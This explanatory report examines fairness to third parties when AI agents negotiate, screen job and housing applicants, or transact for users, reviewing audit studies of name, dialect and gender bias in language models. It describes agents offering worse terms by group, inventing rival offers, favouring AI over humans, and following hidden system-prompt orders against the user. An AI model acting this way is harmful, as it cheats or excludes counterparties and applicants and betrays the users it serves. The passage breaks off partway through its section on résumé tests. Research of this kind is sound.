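# Fairness to Third Parties When AI Agents Negotiate, Screen or Transact for a User

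## Who are the third parties, and what counts as treating them unfairly?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that takes actions for someone, such as sending offers, rejecting applications or making payments. The terms for the people involved come from the law of agency, which developed around human brokers and employees. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, usually the user. A third party is anyone else affected by the agent's dealings. A third party on the other side of a deal, such as a seller or a supplier, is called a counterparty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies these roles to AI agents, along with the agent's duty of loyalty, under which the benefits of its work go to the principal. The agent does not owe this duty to third parties. They did not choose the agent, cannot instruct it and may not know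 it is there, so it can serve its user well and still treat them badly.

When a buyer sends an agent to purchase a used car from a stranger, the buyer is the principal and the seller is the counterparty, and any discount the agent wins reduces what the seller receives. An employer whose agent ranks job applicants is also a principal, but the applicants are waiting for a decision rather than bargaining, and moving one of them up the ranking moves another down. A landlord whose agent picks a tenant is in the same position as the employer, except that the people turned away may already have given notice on their current homes.

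All of these uses exist in some form in 2026, though the car buyer's agent is the least complete. Fortune (2025) reported that the American company CarEdge offers shoppers a $40-a-month agent that writes to dealerships from anonymous email addresses and phone numbers and haggles over the price. Its counterparties are professionals, and CarEdge says live haggling by phone is still "mostly broken" because dealers stall, hang up or refuse. Private individuals also deal with AI, as when sellers on Facebook Marketplace have Meta's AI draft and send replies to buyers (Meta, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reported that a dealer's chatbot offered to buy back a car and the dealer then withdrew the offer as too generous. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, list larger deployments: Walmart's chatbots negotiate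 with suppliers, the clothing retailer ASOS has had a bot that haggles with customers, and the Chinese second-hand market Xianyu has a bargaining agent based on a language model.

Screening, which means sorting, scoring or rejecting applicants before or instead of a human decision, is much further along. Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, surveyed 1,500 American hiring managers and hiring team members. Of the managers, 87% said they use AI somewhere in recruitment, most commonly to screen résumés (58%). LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant searches for candidates itself, and a LinkedIn executive told Business Today (2026) that recruiters who have it review 80% fewer profiles before deciding whom to approach. In housing, the advocacy group TechEquity (2025) surveyed 400 California landlords and found that 57.5% had received tenant reports containing an AI-generated score or recommendation.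 *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes chatbots as fast becoming a main point of first contact between landlords and prospective tenants.

Much of this software gives a person a score or a shortlist and leaves the decision to them, but it has more influence over the outcome than this suggests. Landlords often take screening results at face value, according to *AI + Tenant Screening* (2026), a briefing by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil rights groups. In hiring, a candidate whose profile no recruiter opens has in effect already been rejected.

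### Four complaints

A third party may complain of worse treatment because of a protected trait, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024, *What's in a Name?*). Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of the trait itself, as when a landlord refuses a tenant for being Black. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. In the leading example, *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a power company required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company could not show that a diploma mattered to the job. Disparate impact is unlawful only in certain fields, including employment,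 credit and housing, so the same conduct by an agent can break the law in one of the three cases above but not in another.

Deception is a separate complaint that doesn't depend on group membership. An agent might invent a rival offer, misdescribe the goods, or pass itself off as a person. It might also lie about whom it works for, as when a seller's agent invents an owner who is short of money. An experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that this kind of lie would win better terms. Participants divided 100 points with either another person or an AI agent, taking turns to make offers over at most three stages. They were significantly more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI when its earnings might go to another participant than when they would go to nobody.

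Exploitation of weakness is harder to define. A party's reservation price is the worst price at which they would still make the deal. Suppose the buyer of an old bicycle would pay up to $100 and the seller would take as little as $60. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The $40 difference is the surplus, which the agreed price divides between them. At $70, the buyer gets $30 of it and the seller gets $10. In general, if the buyer's reservation price is *b*, the seller's is *s* and the agreed price is *p*, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. These gains always add up to *b* − *s*, so each extra dollar one side gains from a better price is a dollar the other loses. A lopsided split is therefore not a wrong in itself, since haggling is a contest over how to divide the surplus.

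Now suppose the seller needs cash by Friday and would take $40. If the agent works this out from the seller's messages and holds out for $45, the seller gets $5 of a $60 surplus. Nobody has lied or used a protected trait, yet many people would feel that something had gone wrong. Others would call it ordinary bargaining. In the standard economic model of alternating offers, the two sides' relative patience determines the split, so impatience weakens a side's position. Fu and colleagues included this in their game by shrinking the players' payoffs at different rates, so that an even division agreed at the second stage was worth 30 points to the more patient player and 20 to the other.

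People may also be at a particular disadvantage when they deal with machines. In experiments by Shen and Jin, reviewed by Fu and colleagues, consumers made smaller adjustments to their counteroffers against an algorithm than against a person, because they thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among participants from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the size of the effect in a real market is unknown.

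The remaining complaint is being excluded without a reason or a way to appeal. In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, got an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* recounts that Louis sent references from two landlords showing sixteen years of rent paid early or on time. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. The service was a scoring algorithm from SafeRent Solutions, not an AI agent in the sense used here, but an applicant turned down by an agent could be in the same position.

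Reasons and appeals matter partly because the records behind a rejection are often wrong. According to *Rental Housing* (2025), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), renters and others sent the federal consumer finance regulator about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022, and about 17,200 of them concerned inaccurate information. Even an accurate record can mislead. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights describes Mikhail Arroyo, a young disabled man whose mother applied for him to move into her building. A screening tool flagged a criminal record, and the application failed. Arroyo had no conviction, only a dismissed theft charge. A person who read the file might have seen this at once, and an applicant who knew the reason could have pointed it out. One screening company told GAO that renters can check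 their information and add comments before they apply.

### Three sources

Unfairness to a third party can come from the user's instruction, as when a landlord tells an agent to avoid families with children and the agent obeys. Most instructions are less blunt. *HireWatch* (2026), a test of legal compliance in hiring, gave 18 language models a job description and other material about the vacancy, and had them choose 25 interview questions from a bank of 200. The test varied the surrounding material over seven levels of escalating pressure and tried four versions of an instruction about the law. Telling the models to comply with the law reduced the number of unlawful questions but did not eliminate them, so a well-meaning employer cannot rely on that instruction alone to prevent them.

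The company that deploys an agent usually gives it standing instructions too, in a system prompt that generally takes priority over what the user types. *AI Agents and the Law* raises this as a threat to the agent's loyalty, since the company could secretly include orders that conflict with the user's. The company could also use the system prompt to tell the agent to treat certain third parties worse, without the user knowing.

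A model can also bring its own bias, learned from its training text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models from nine organisations rated texts in African American Vernacular English and in standard American English. All 19 rated the writers of the African American Vernacular English texts as less hireable, and the gap was statistically significant in 14 of them after correction for multiple tests. All 19 also rated the tone of those texts as less professional, by a wider margin. Dialect served here as a proxy, which is a feature, such as a name or a postcode, that carries information about a protected trait. The gap was much more uniform across models when dialect signalled race than when a name did, so an employer who removes names from applications may leave the stronger cue in place.

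Proxies can also lead to unfair treatment when the user's goal is neutral. A landlord asks for the tenant most likely to pay the rent, and the software relies on credit history because it predicts payment, at least for some people. Louis's lawsuit challenged this practice. Her lawyers argued that SafeRent's score ignored the voucher that would help pay the rent, and that heavy reliance on credit data hurt Black and Hispanic voucher holders, whose median credit scores are lower for historical reasons. One of the lawyers told ABC News that the choice of data can have "the same effect as if you told it to discriminate intentionally". SafeRent agreed to pay over $2.2 million and change its product, but it admitted no fault and maintained that its scores were lawful, so the case did not resolve whether the practice was justified.

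*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on harmless requests of this sort. An agent can carry out each task lawfully or unlawfully, and the possible breaches include discrimination. The benchmark compares the agent's actual commands with a rubric drawn from European Union law.

The line between learned bias and a neutral goal is blurry, but it affects what can be done about unfair treatment. If a model marks down applicants for a dialect that has no bearing on the job, the employer loses nothing by removing the effect. But a credit score may help predict what a landlord wants to know, in which case removing it makes the prediction less accurate. Someone then has to decide whether the prediction is good enough to justify the harm.

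### Reading a gap between groups

The usual tool for finding discrimination is the paired audit, which compares outcomes for cases that are identical except for one trait. It dates from the American civil rights movement, when matched pairs of testers, for example one Black and one white, applied for the same home or job. Later researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Salinas and colleagues applied the method to language models, using 42 prompts that included requests for advice on how much to offer a named person for a bicycle or a car and what starting salary to offer a named recruit. They ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names, producing 168,000 responses. Names associated with Black women got the least advantageous results overall.

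Salinas and colleagues say the gap may amount to disparate impact rather than disparate treatment, because their design varies the name and not race itself. They acknowledge that some legal scholars disagree, and a final verdict would depend on whether the gap can be justified in the particular setting. The user's instruction cannot explain the gap, since the request was worded the same way for every name. The design does not show what the model inferred from the name. A low offer could reflect a lower estimate of what the goods are worth, or of the least this seller would accept. When the prompt included a figure such as the car's estimated market value, the gap disappeared in most scenarios, which is consistent with the idea that models fill in missing facts with stereotypes but does not prove it.

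Gaps in real outcomes are even harder to interpret, because the cases are no longer identical. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the economic literature, presents a useful decomposition by Bohren, Hull and Imas, in which total discrimination is the sum of a direct part and a systemic part. The direct part is different treatment of people whose files look the same. The systemic part comes from differences in the files that arose earlier in life or in other areas of life.

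Suppose an employer's agent shortlists everyone with five years' experience, and 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women qualify. The agent treats identical files identically, so the direct part is zero and the whole gap of 20 percentage points is systemic. Suppose instead that the men and women have the same experience, but the agent marks the women down. The shortlist again has 50 men and 30 women, but the gap is now entirely direct. The two cases can't be distinguished from the totals alone. A paired audit would detect the unequal treatment in the second case but find no problem in the first, even if five years' experience has nothing to do with the job.

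The absence of an overall gap is not conclusive either, because an average over the whole pipeline can hide disparities within it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, with no statistically significant disparity, but the audit found five such disparities within the process. In shortlisting, for instance, the worse-off sex was selected at 0.786 times the rate of the other for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 times for full-time jobs. People over 55 did not appear at all, although they make up 15.6% of the labour force.

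Paired audits can also miss unfair treatment. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that they usually test a single episode, such as one job search or one credit application, while much of the harm of discrimination builds up over a lifetime. An applicant put at a small disadvantage by every employer's agent is worse off than any one test would show, particularly if many employers use the same model. Comparisons between groups also cannot detect unfairness that does not depend on group membership. An agent that invents a rival offer for every seller it meets, or never gives rejected applicants a reason, may produce no difference between groups.

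## Do AI negotiators offer worse terms to some groups of people?

In simple tests, language models from 2023 and 2024 suggested lower offers to sellers whose names signalled that they were Black or female. Results for newer models are more mixed. Most retests concern hiring, loans or medicine, and several found no gap or a small one in the opposite direction. The rest of the negotiation can also shrink or widen a gap in offers before the two sides agree a price.

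### How human dealers behave

The best-known evidence on human negotiators comes from paired audits of car dealers. In *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain over 306 cars at 153 Chicago-area dealerships. Two testers, one of them always a white man, visited each dealership, usually within a few days of each other. All the testers were between 28 and 32, wore similar clothes, drove similar rented cars and told dealers they could arrange their own financing. The testers did not know that the study was about discrimination.

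They also followed a script. The tester waited for the dealer to name a price, then countered with an estimate of what the car had cost the dealer. At some dealerships the tester went on to split the difference, answering each new price with the average of the two sides' latest offers. At others the tester raised the offer by a set formula, whatever the dealer did. The test ended when the dealer accepted or refused to go on, and nobody bought a car. The dealers' average profit, had the testers accepted, would have been:

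| Tester | On the first offer | On the final offer | Share of first profit conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 | 45% |
| White women | $1,127 | $656 | 42% |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 | 27% |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | 15% |

By the end of bargaining, dealers were asking Black men for about $1,100 more than white men, and Black women for $410 more. The $92 difference for white women was not statistically significant. Black men got the highest opening price, $935 above that for white men, and the smallest concession, so the gap grew during bargaining. The differences in concessions were not statistically significant.

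The exact figures call for some caution. Only five of the testers were Black men. Ayres (1995) recalls that in an initial test in 1991 it was Black women who fared worst, with markups more than three times those of white men, while Black men's were more than twice those of white men. *Race effects on eBay* (2015) adds that in-person audits can't entirely rule out differences in testers' behaviour that are correlated with race. The tests also measured offers rather than sales. In American household spending data, white and minority buyers paid about the same for new cars on average, although prices varied more among Black buyers. Real buyers can leave and try another dealer, which the testers' script did not allow for.

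Ayres and Siegelman found some support for two kinds of explanation. Some dealers may have been hostile, and others may have used race and sex to guess the most a customer would pay. The second motive can lead dealers to quote higher prices to a group even if it is poorer on average. Some dealerships may earn up to half their profits from a tenth of their sales, so a dealer who believes that a few more Black customers than white ones would accept a very high markup can profit by starting with a high price for all Black customers.

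An AI agent could offer some groups worse terms without any hostility toward them, just by treating a name as a clue to what the other side will accept.

### Tests on older models

Researchers can send a language model word-for-word identical messages, which removes the problem of the tester's behaviour. Salinas and colleagues took this approach, using purchase prompts that asked what opening offer the user should make to a named seller for a bicycle, a car or a house. They mainly tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4. They chose first names that Americans in an earlier survey had most consistently read as Black or white, and paired them with the surnames Washington and Becker.

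Each purchase prompt came in three versions. The first named only the seller and the type of goods. The second added details, such as the make, model and year of a car. The third also gave a figure for the item's value, such as a Kelley Blue Book value (a standard American estimate of used-car prices) of $15,000 for a 2015 Honda Accord. The model always had to reply with only a number.

With the least detailed prompt, GPT-4 suggested much lower opening offers for a bicycle or car when the seller's name was associated with Black people. Names associated with women also drew lower offers than men's names, whether the item was a bicycle, a car or a house. Adding descriptive detail usually narrowed the gaps, but for the house it created a racial gap and reversed the gender gap. Some of those answers included the explicit assumption that the white seller's neighbourhood had higher prices per square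 foot. When the prompt included an estimated value, the suggested offers were nearly identical across groups for all three items. Results were broadly similar for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Google's PaLM 2, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large.

Something similar happens among people. The Dish's *Discrimination On The Lot* (2013) describes a study of car repair shops by Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer. Women who phoned for a quote without mentioning a price were quoted higher prices than men, probably because the shops assumed women knew less about prices. The article passes on the advice to arrive "with a price of your own".

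The numeric result is encouraging for AI agents, since many deals start from a known market value. But the figures in these prompts were independent estimates. Salinas and colleagues did not test whether a seller's asking price, which an agent has reason to distrust, would close the gap on its own. Many goods and services, such as a freelancer's time or a box of old records, also have no guide price. The bigger limitation is that the models gave one piece of advice and did not negotiate a price with the seller.

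Khaki and Choi, in the journal *Mathematics* (2026), had GPT-4 Turbo agents bargain as buyers and sellers, giving each a male or female identity that was white, Black, Asian or Latino. In some games the players knew each other's race and gender, and in others, the blind games, they did not. Whichever side had this information made more profit than it did in the blind games. OwnYourAI's *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, reports that sellers made $5.85 in the blind games and that informed sellers made $1.03 more from Latino buyers than from white ones. That difference would be a large effect, roughly 18% of the blind-game profit, but the figures come second-hand from a company that sells AI services.

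GPT-4 Turbo played both sides of the game, so a Latino buyer's worse result could come from how the model treated the buyer when playing the seller or from how it played the buyer. Comparison with blind games helps separate the two, because withholding the buyer's identity from the seller changes only what the seller knows. Even so, it is unclear why information helped both buyers and sellers. The model may have been applying stereotypes, or it may have bargained harder whenever it had something specific to say about its opponent.

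Khaki and Choi also found that extra instructions to the buyer could reduce the bias. According to OwnYourAI, one was to act desperate and beg. Buyers then made counteroffers 13% lower and negotiated about 23% longer. This would be an odd remedy, since the people receiving worse terms would have to know about the problem and do the extra work.

### Personas and outgroups

Bias between agents does not always disadvantage the groups that fared worse at the car dealerships. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) gave agents a gender or racial persona and had them debate an agent without one. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, debated 455 graduate-level science questions and 854 contested claims, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. The same three models wrote the opening arguments, and the researchers reused these for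 every persona so that only the label changed.

They then measured a persona's trustworthiness as the share of cases in which the other agent adopted its view, and its insistence as the share in which it kept its own view. Averaged over the models and tasks, the most and least trusted personas in a set differed by 6.7 percentage points, and the most and least insistent by 4.7. White and male personas tended to be the least trusted. With GPT-4o, for example, a white persona convinced the other agent in 66.4% of the persuasion cases, at least 9.9 points below any other racial persona. Agents also adopted the other agent's view more often when both had the same persona.

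None of these agents bargained over money, so the study doesn't directly measure effects on prices. It is relevant because haggling involves giving reasons ("the tyres are new") and holding out, and the speaker's label affected both. But the results give little support to the idea that models simply copy the pattern found among human dealers.

An agent might also distinguish between AI systems and people. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are meaningless. They sorted 64 agents into two groups. An agent then divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, where giving more to one recipient meant giving less to the other. An agent that favoured neither recipient would choose an option near the middle.

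When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents shifted points towards their own group. The shift was statistically significant under all three payoff schemes, which varied how much the other group lost for each point gained. The shift disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, but it persisted when the agents were unsure whether the others were human.

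Negotiating agents will often be unsure whether they are dealing with a person or an AI. A seller on Facebook Marketplace may be a person whose replies Meta's AI drafted, and the message may not reveal this. In the experiment, though, the points were worth nothing, the agents had no user to serve, and the group labels were their only information. An agent trying to buy a sofa has better reasons for choosing an offer, and these may well outweigh a mild preference for its own kind.

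AI agents may also disadvantage people who write their own sales pitches. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models choosing between descriptions of the same product mostly picked the one written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over the one written by a human. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed those results and detected no extra preference for a model's own writing. If the general preference carries over to shopping agents, a seller who writes an advert without AI could lose the sale before negotiation starts, whichever company made the buyer's agent.

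### Retests on newer models

Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) is a useful check on the earlier findings because it fixed its comparisons in advance. It gave models applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only by name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether the model had to rate the applicants or rank them affected the results about as much as the names did.

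*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) covered the same three fields with four models and 7,909 decisions. Its loan task comes closest to bargaining, because the model chose one of five interest-rate bands as well as approving or refusing the loan. The only consistent group effect that survived the paper's tests was in hiring, where white men's names received the lowest scores. The effect was small, between 0.16 and 0.31 of the standard deviation in scores when the same model was asked again. Three of the four models came from one provider, so Morla and colleagues do not generalise to AI agents as a whole.

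They also identified a statistical mistake that may have exaggerated gaps elsewhere. Suppose a model scores the same loan applicant under six names, and the highest and lowest scores differ by 5 points. To check for noise, a researcher runs one of the names twice and gets a difference of 2 points. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because six random scores usually spread more widely than two. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the range of six scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two. So if two runs typically differ by 2 points, six equally treated names would spread over about 4.5 points on average. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity.

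Some newer results still show unequal treatment. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested favoured names associated with women and white people, as well as older-sounding and more popular names, though the choices were contrived. Other results concern the user instead of the third party. *EconEvals* (2025) changed the user's name in a test of how impatient six models were in economic choices, and found no significant difference between Black and white names. But *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) found that four recent models recommended lower salary targets to female job candidates than to equally qualified men.

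These results don't show that developers have solved the problem that Salinas and colleagues found, because some of the apparent improvement could come from a change of task. The newer audits mostly have the model make a decision about a complete file that includes a work history or financial record. In the older study, the gaps were largest when the prompt gave the model almost nothing except the name. Salinas and colleagues had already noted other work on hiring and other decisions in which models favoured minorities.

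### From the opening offer to the price

Suppose two sellers list the same model of car for $10,000, and a buyer's agent first offers one $8,000 and the other $7,400. If each negotiation settles midway between the asking price and the opening offer, the sellers get $9,000 and $8,700, so a $600 gap in opening offers leads to a $300 gap in price.

More generally, let *A* be the asking price, *O* the agent's opening offer and *c* the share of the distance between them that the agent concedes. The price is then *O* + *c*(*A* − *O*). If the agent concedes the same share to both sellers, the price gap is the opening gap multiplied by 1 − *c*, so any concession shrinks it. But if the agent also treats the sellers differently during the talks, conceding half the distance to the first and only a quarter to the second, they get $9,000 and $8,050, and the gap grows to $950. Something like this happened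 to the Black men at the Chicago dealerships.

A gap in opening offers could also have no effect on the final price. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators consistently settled near $230,000, the midpoint between the two sides' reservation prices. If an agent always settled at the midpoint, two sellers with the same reservation price would get the same price whatever the opening offers. The language models in that study reached less balanced deals. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, drifted to $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept, whether it played the buyer or the seller.

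The effect of the opening offer therefore depends on anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgements towards it. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) gives an example of two GPT-4o agents negotiating over an apartment. When the seller opened at $2,550, they settled at $2,150. When the seller was instructed to use an anchor and opened at $2,750, they settled at $2,450. The opening was $200 higher, and the final price $300 higher. This is one pair of conversations, and the instruction may have made the seller tougher throughout. When OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, played the buyer, it resisted the high opening and kept pressing towards its own target.

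Later models still show some anchoring. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, ran 100 negotiations in which each model played both buyer and seller. They drew the seller's reservation price at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's between 60 and 80, and the seller always made the first offer. The rank correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that a higher opening offer always went with a higher final price.

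These correlations probably overstate the effect. Ríos and colleagues subtracted the seller's reservation price from both numbers and divided by the surplus, which is the gap between the two reservation prices. Because both calculations use the same two figures, the results would tend to move together somewhat even if the opening had no influence. The models also chose their own openings, and a seller that tends to open high may also tend to concede slowly. An experiment that assigned openings at random would separate the effect of the opening from the effect of these tendencies.

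In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bargained over several issues at once, and opening anchors heavily shaped the final agreements. The agents could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get a better deal. Together with the other evidence, this makes it seem reasonable to expect at least part of an opening gap to reach the price, especially when the other side is an AI agent of this kind. I would not put much weight on the figure of one half.

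Ríos and colleagues also noticed that sellers with quite different reservation prices opened at the same round numbers, often 50. An agent that rounds its offers would eliminate many small biases, because it would offer both sellers $8,000. Occasionally, though, a slight bias would move an offer down to the next round number, and the second seller's opening offer would be $500 lower.

An agent can also end up charging people different prices when it makes everyone the same opening offer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a seller that opened at an extreme price and then conceded charged buyers different amounts depending on how hard they resisted. It took 88.4% of the surplus when the buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The buyers were AI agents, but people also vary in how hard they push back. If poorer people hold out less against an algorithm, as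 the experiments by Shen and Jin described earlier suggest, an agent that uses the same strategy with everyone could extract more from them without knowing anything about them. A paired audit that held the buyers' replies constant would not detect this.

### Do names and personas tell us about real agents?

The main objection to this research is that it has little to do with the agents people use. A bare name is a poor stand-in for race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely points to one clean attribute, and Morla and colleagues found that impressions of social class tracked race in the names they used. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that whether a model appears biased can depend on the cue used to signal a person's group. Personas are even less realistic,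 since few sellers state their race. A deployed agent would also have the listing, recent sales of similar goods and everything the seller had written. A good estimate of the market value might be enough to make the name irrelevant, judging by the evidence from Salinas and colleagues.

An AI negotiator may not learn the other party's name. *Private Again* (2026) argues that once people negotiate through their own agents, the other side loses the location, purchase history and inferred demographics that price discrimination depends on. CarEdge's agent already writes to dealers from anonymous addresses. If both parties used agents like this, neither agent would have much information on which to base unequal terms.

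This objection is partly right. The effect sizes from persona studies shouldn't be read as forecasts of what a Latino buyer will pay or a white seller will receive, and a gap found with a one-line prompt does not establish a gap in real sales. But the point about names is less convincing. If an agent offers Lakisha Washington less for her car because her name suggests that she is poor, and not because of her race, she and other people with names like hers still get less. The agent's reason may matter a great deal for a legal claim, but it matters less for knowing who loses money.

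More realism does not always reduce bias, either. Morla and colleagues cite a hiring study by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt included realistic detail. A real negotiation also supplies cues that a name test leaves out. For instance, the counterparty's messages may reveal the kind of dialect that models marked down in the annotation study described earlier.

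A private seller who answers messages personally, from a profile with a name and photograph, lacks the anonymity that an agent would provide and is therefore more exposed to discrimination by the buyer's agent. But anonymity also makes discrimination harder to prove, as the full title of *Private Again* indicates. Without a record of who the counterparties were, nobody can compare the prices that different groups received.

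A more convincing test would look like the Chicago audits with the roles reversed. Researchers would take an agent that people actually use, have it buy the same goods from sellers who differ in name or dialect, and follow each negotiation to an agreed price. Half the sellers would supply a market valuation, and some would follow a fixed script while others replied freely. Collecting the data need not be expensive. Morla and colleagues say their simpler benchmark costs less than ten dollars per model to run.

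## Do AI agents screen job and housing applicants fairly?

In résumé tests, recent language models mostly treat applicants with Black and white names nearly alike. Where gaps appear, they usually favour Black and female applicants, so the racial gap is the reverse of the one found among human employers. Results vary with the model, the question and the details in the prompt, so an employer can't assume its own system is fair because a test elsewhere found no bias. Models favour applications written with AI help much more strongly than they favour applicants of any race or gender. There is little evidence on housing.

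### From the file to the shortlist

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job and has time to interview 12 people. Its agent first converts each application to plain text, then judges how well the text fits the job. Agents commonly judge fit in one of two ways.

One way to screen job applicants is with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The agent makes a list for the job description and one for each résumé, and scales every list to length 1. It then multiplies each number in the job's list by the number in the same position in the résumé's list and adds up the results. The total is called the cosine similarity, and a higher total means a closer match. With lists of two numbers, a job at (0.6, 0.8) and a résumé at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a résumé at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The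 other way is to ask a chat model for a yes or no, a score out of five, or a ranking of several candidates.

The agent then applies a cut-off, here the top 3%, and passes the survivors to a recruiter, often with a few sentences about each.

Bias can enter as soon as the model reads an application, because a name, pronoun, college or club membership can act as a proxy for traits such as gender or race. These cues can matter more when the application contains little other information. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found significant gender gaps in 63% of tests with full résumés, but in 85.2% of tests with only a name and a job title.

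When an agent compares candidates, the order in which they are listed can also affect the ranking. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an advantage at least comparable to any effect of race in the same rankings. This advantage is small, but an agent that always lists applicants alphabetically would keep giving it to people whose names come early in the alphabet.

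The cut-off can then turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. A common American rule of thumb compares selection rates: if one group's rate is below four fifths of the most successful group's, the procedure deserves a closer look. Suppose an agent selects 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 44 of 200 from another. The rates are 30% and 22%, and 22 ÷ 30 is 0.73, which is below 0.8. Selecting four more people from the second group would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8. Failing the rule doesn't prove bias, because with groups of this size a random draw would produce a gap at least this wide about 9% of the time. (The legal force of such a gap is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

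A strict cut-off makes the rule harder to meet. Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the model's bias lowers one group's average by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the agent passes half of the favoured group, it passes 42% of the other, a ratio of 0.84. If it passes only a tenth of the favoured group, it passes 6.9% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.69 even though the model is no more biased. A screen that meets the rule when tested at a loose cut-off could therefore fail it when an employer uses a stricter one for a very popular job.

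### What the résumé tests found

The baseline for judging AI agents is how human employers treat applicants. In the largest American field experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of past work that distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

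Wilson and Caliskan's study is the best-known early test of language models as résumé screeners. They put different first names on 554 résumés and had three embedding models select the 10% that most closely matched each of 571 job descriptions. The résumés and job descriptions came from nine occupations, so testing each model in each occupation gave 27 comparisons. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of them and Black names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. Among men's names alone, white names did better in all 27.

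These percentages are the share of tests in which a gap was statistically significant. They don't measure how many applicants lost out or by how much. The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main test, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were about five and a half times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the make-up of the American population. When they used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

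So the models may have favored familiar names at least as much as white ones. Developers would need a different remedy for that bias, but applicants with unusual names would still be at a disadvantage, and Black men's names are likely to be rarer in real applicant pools.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied the design of the big field experiment more closely. They used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of profiles for each, with the profiles in a pair identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name. Fourteen chat models then decided whether each person should get a phone interview. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, almost the same as the gap among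 human employers.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine of them favoured Black names, though two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Thirteen models completed the gender test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was again the only one to favour men. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for some of the models, with positive numbers meaning an advantage for white or male names.

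| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

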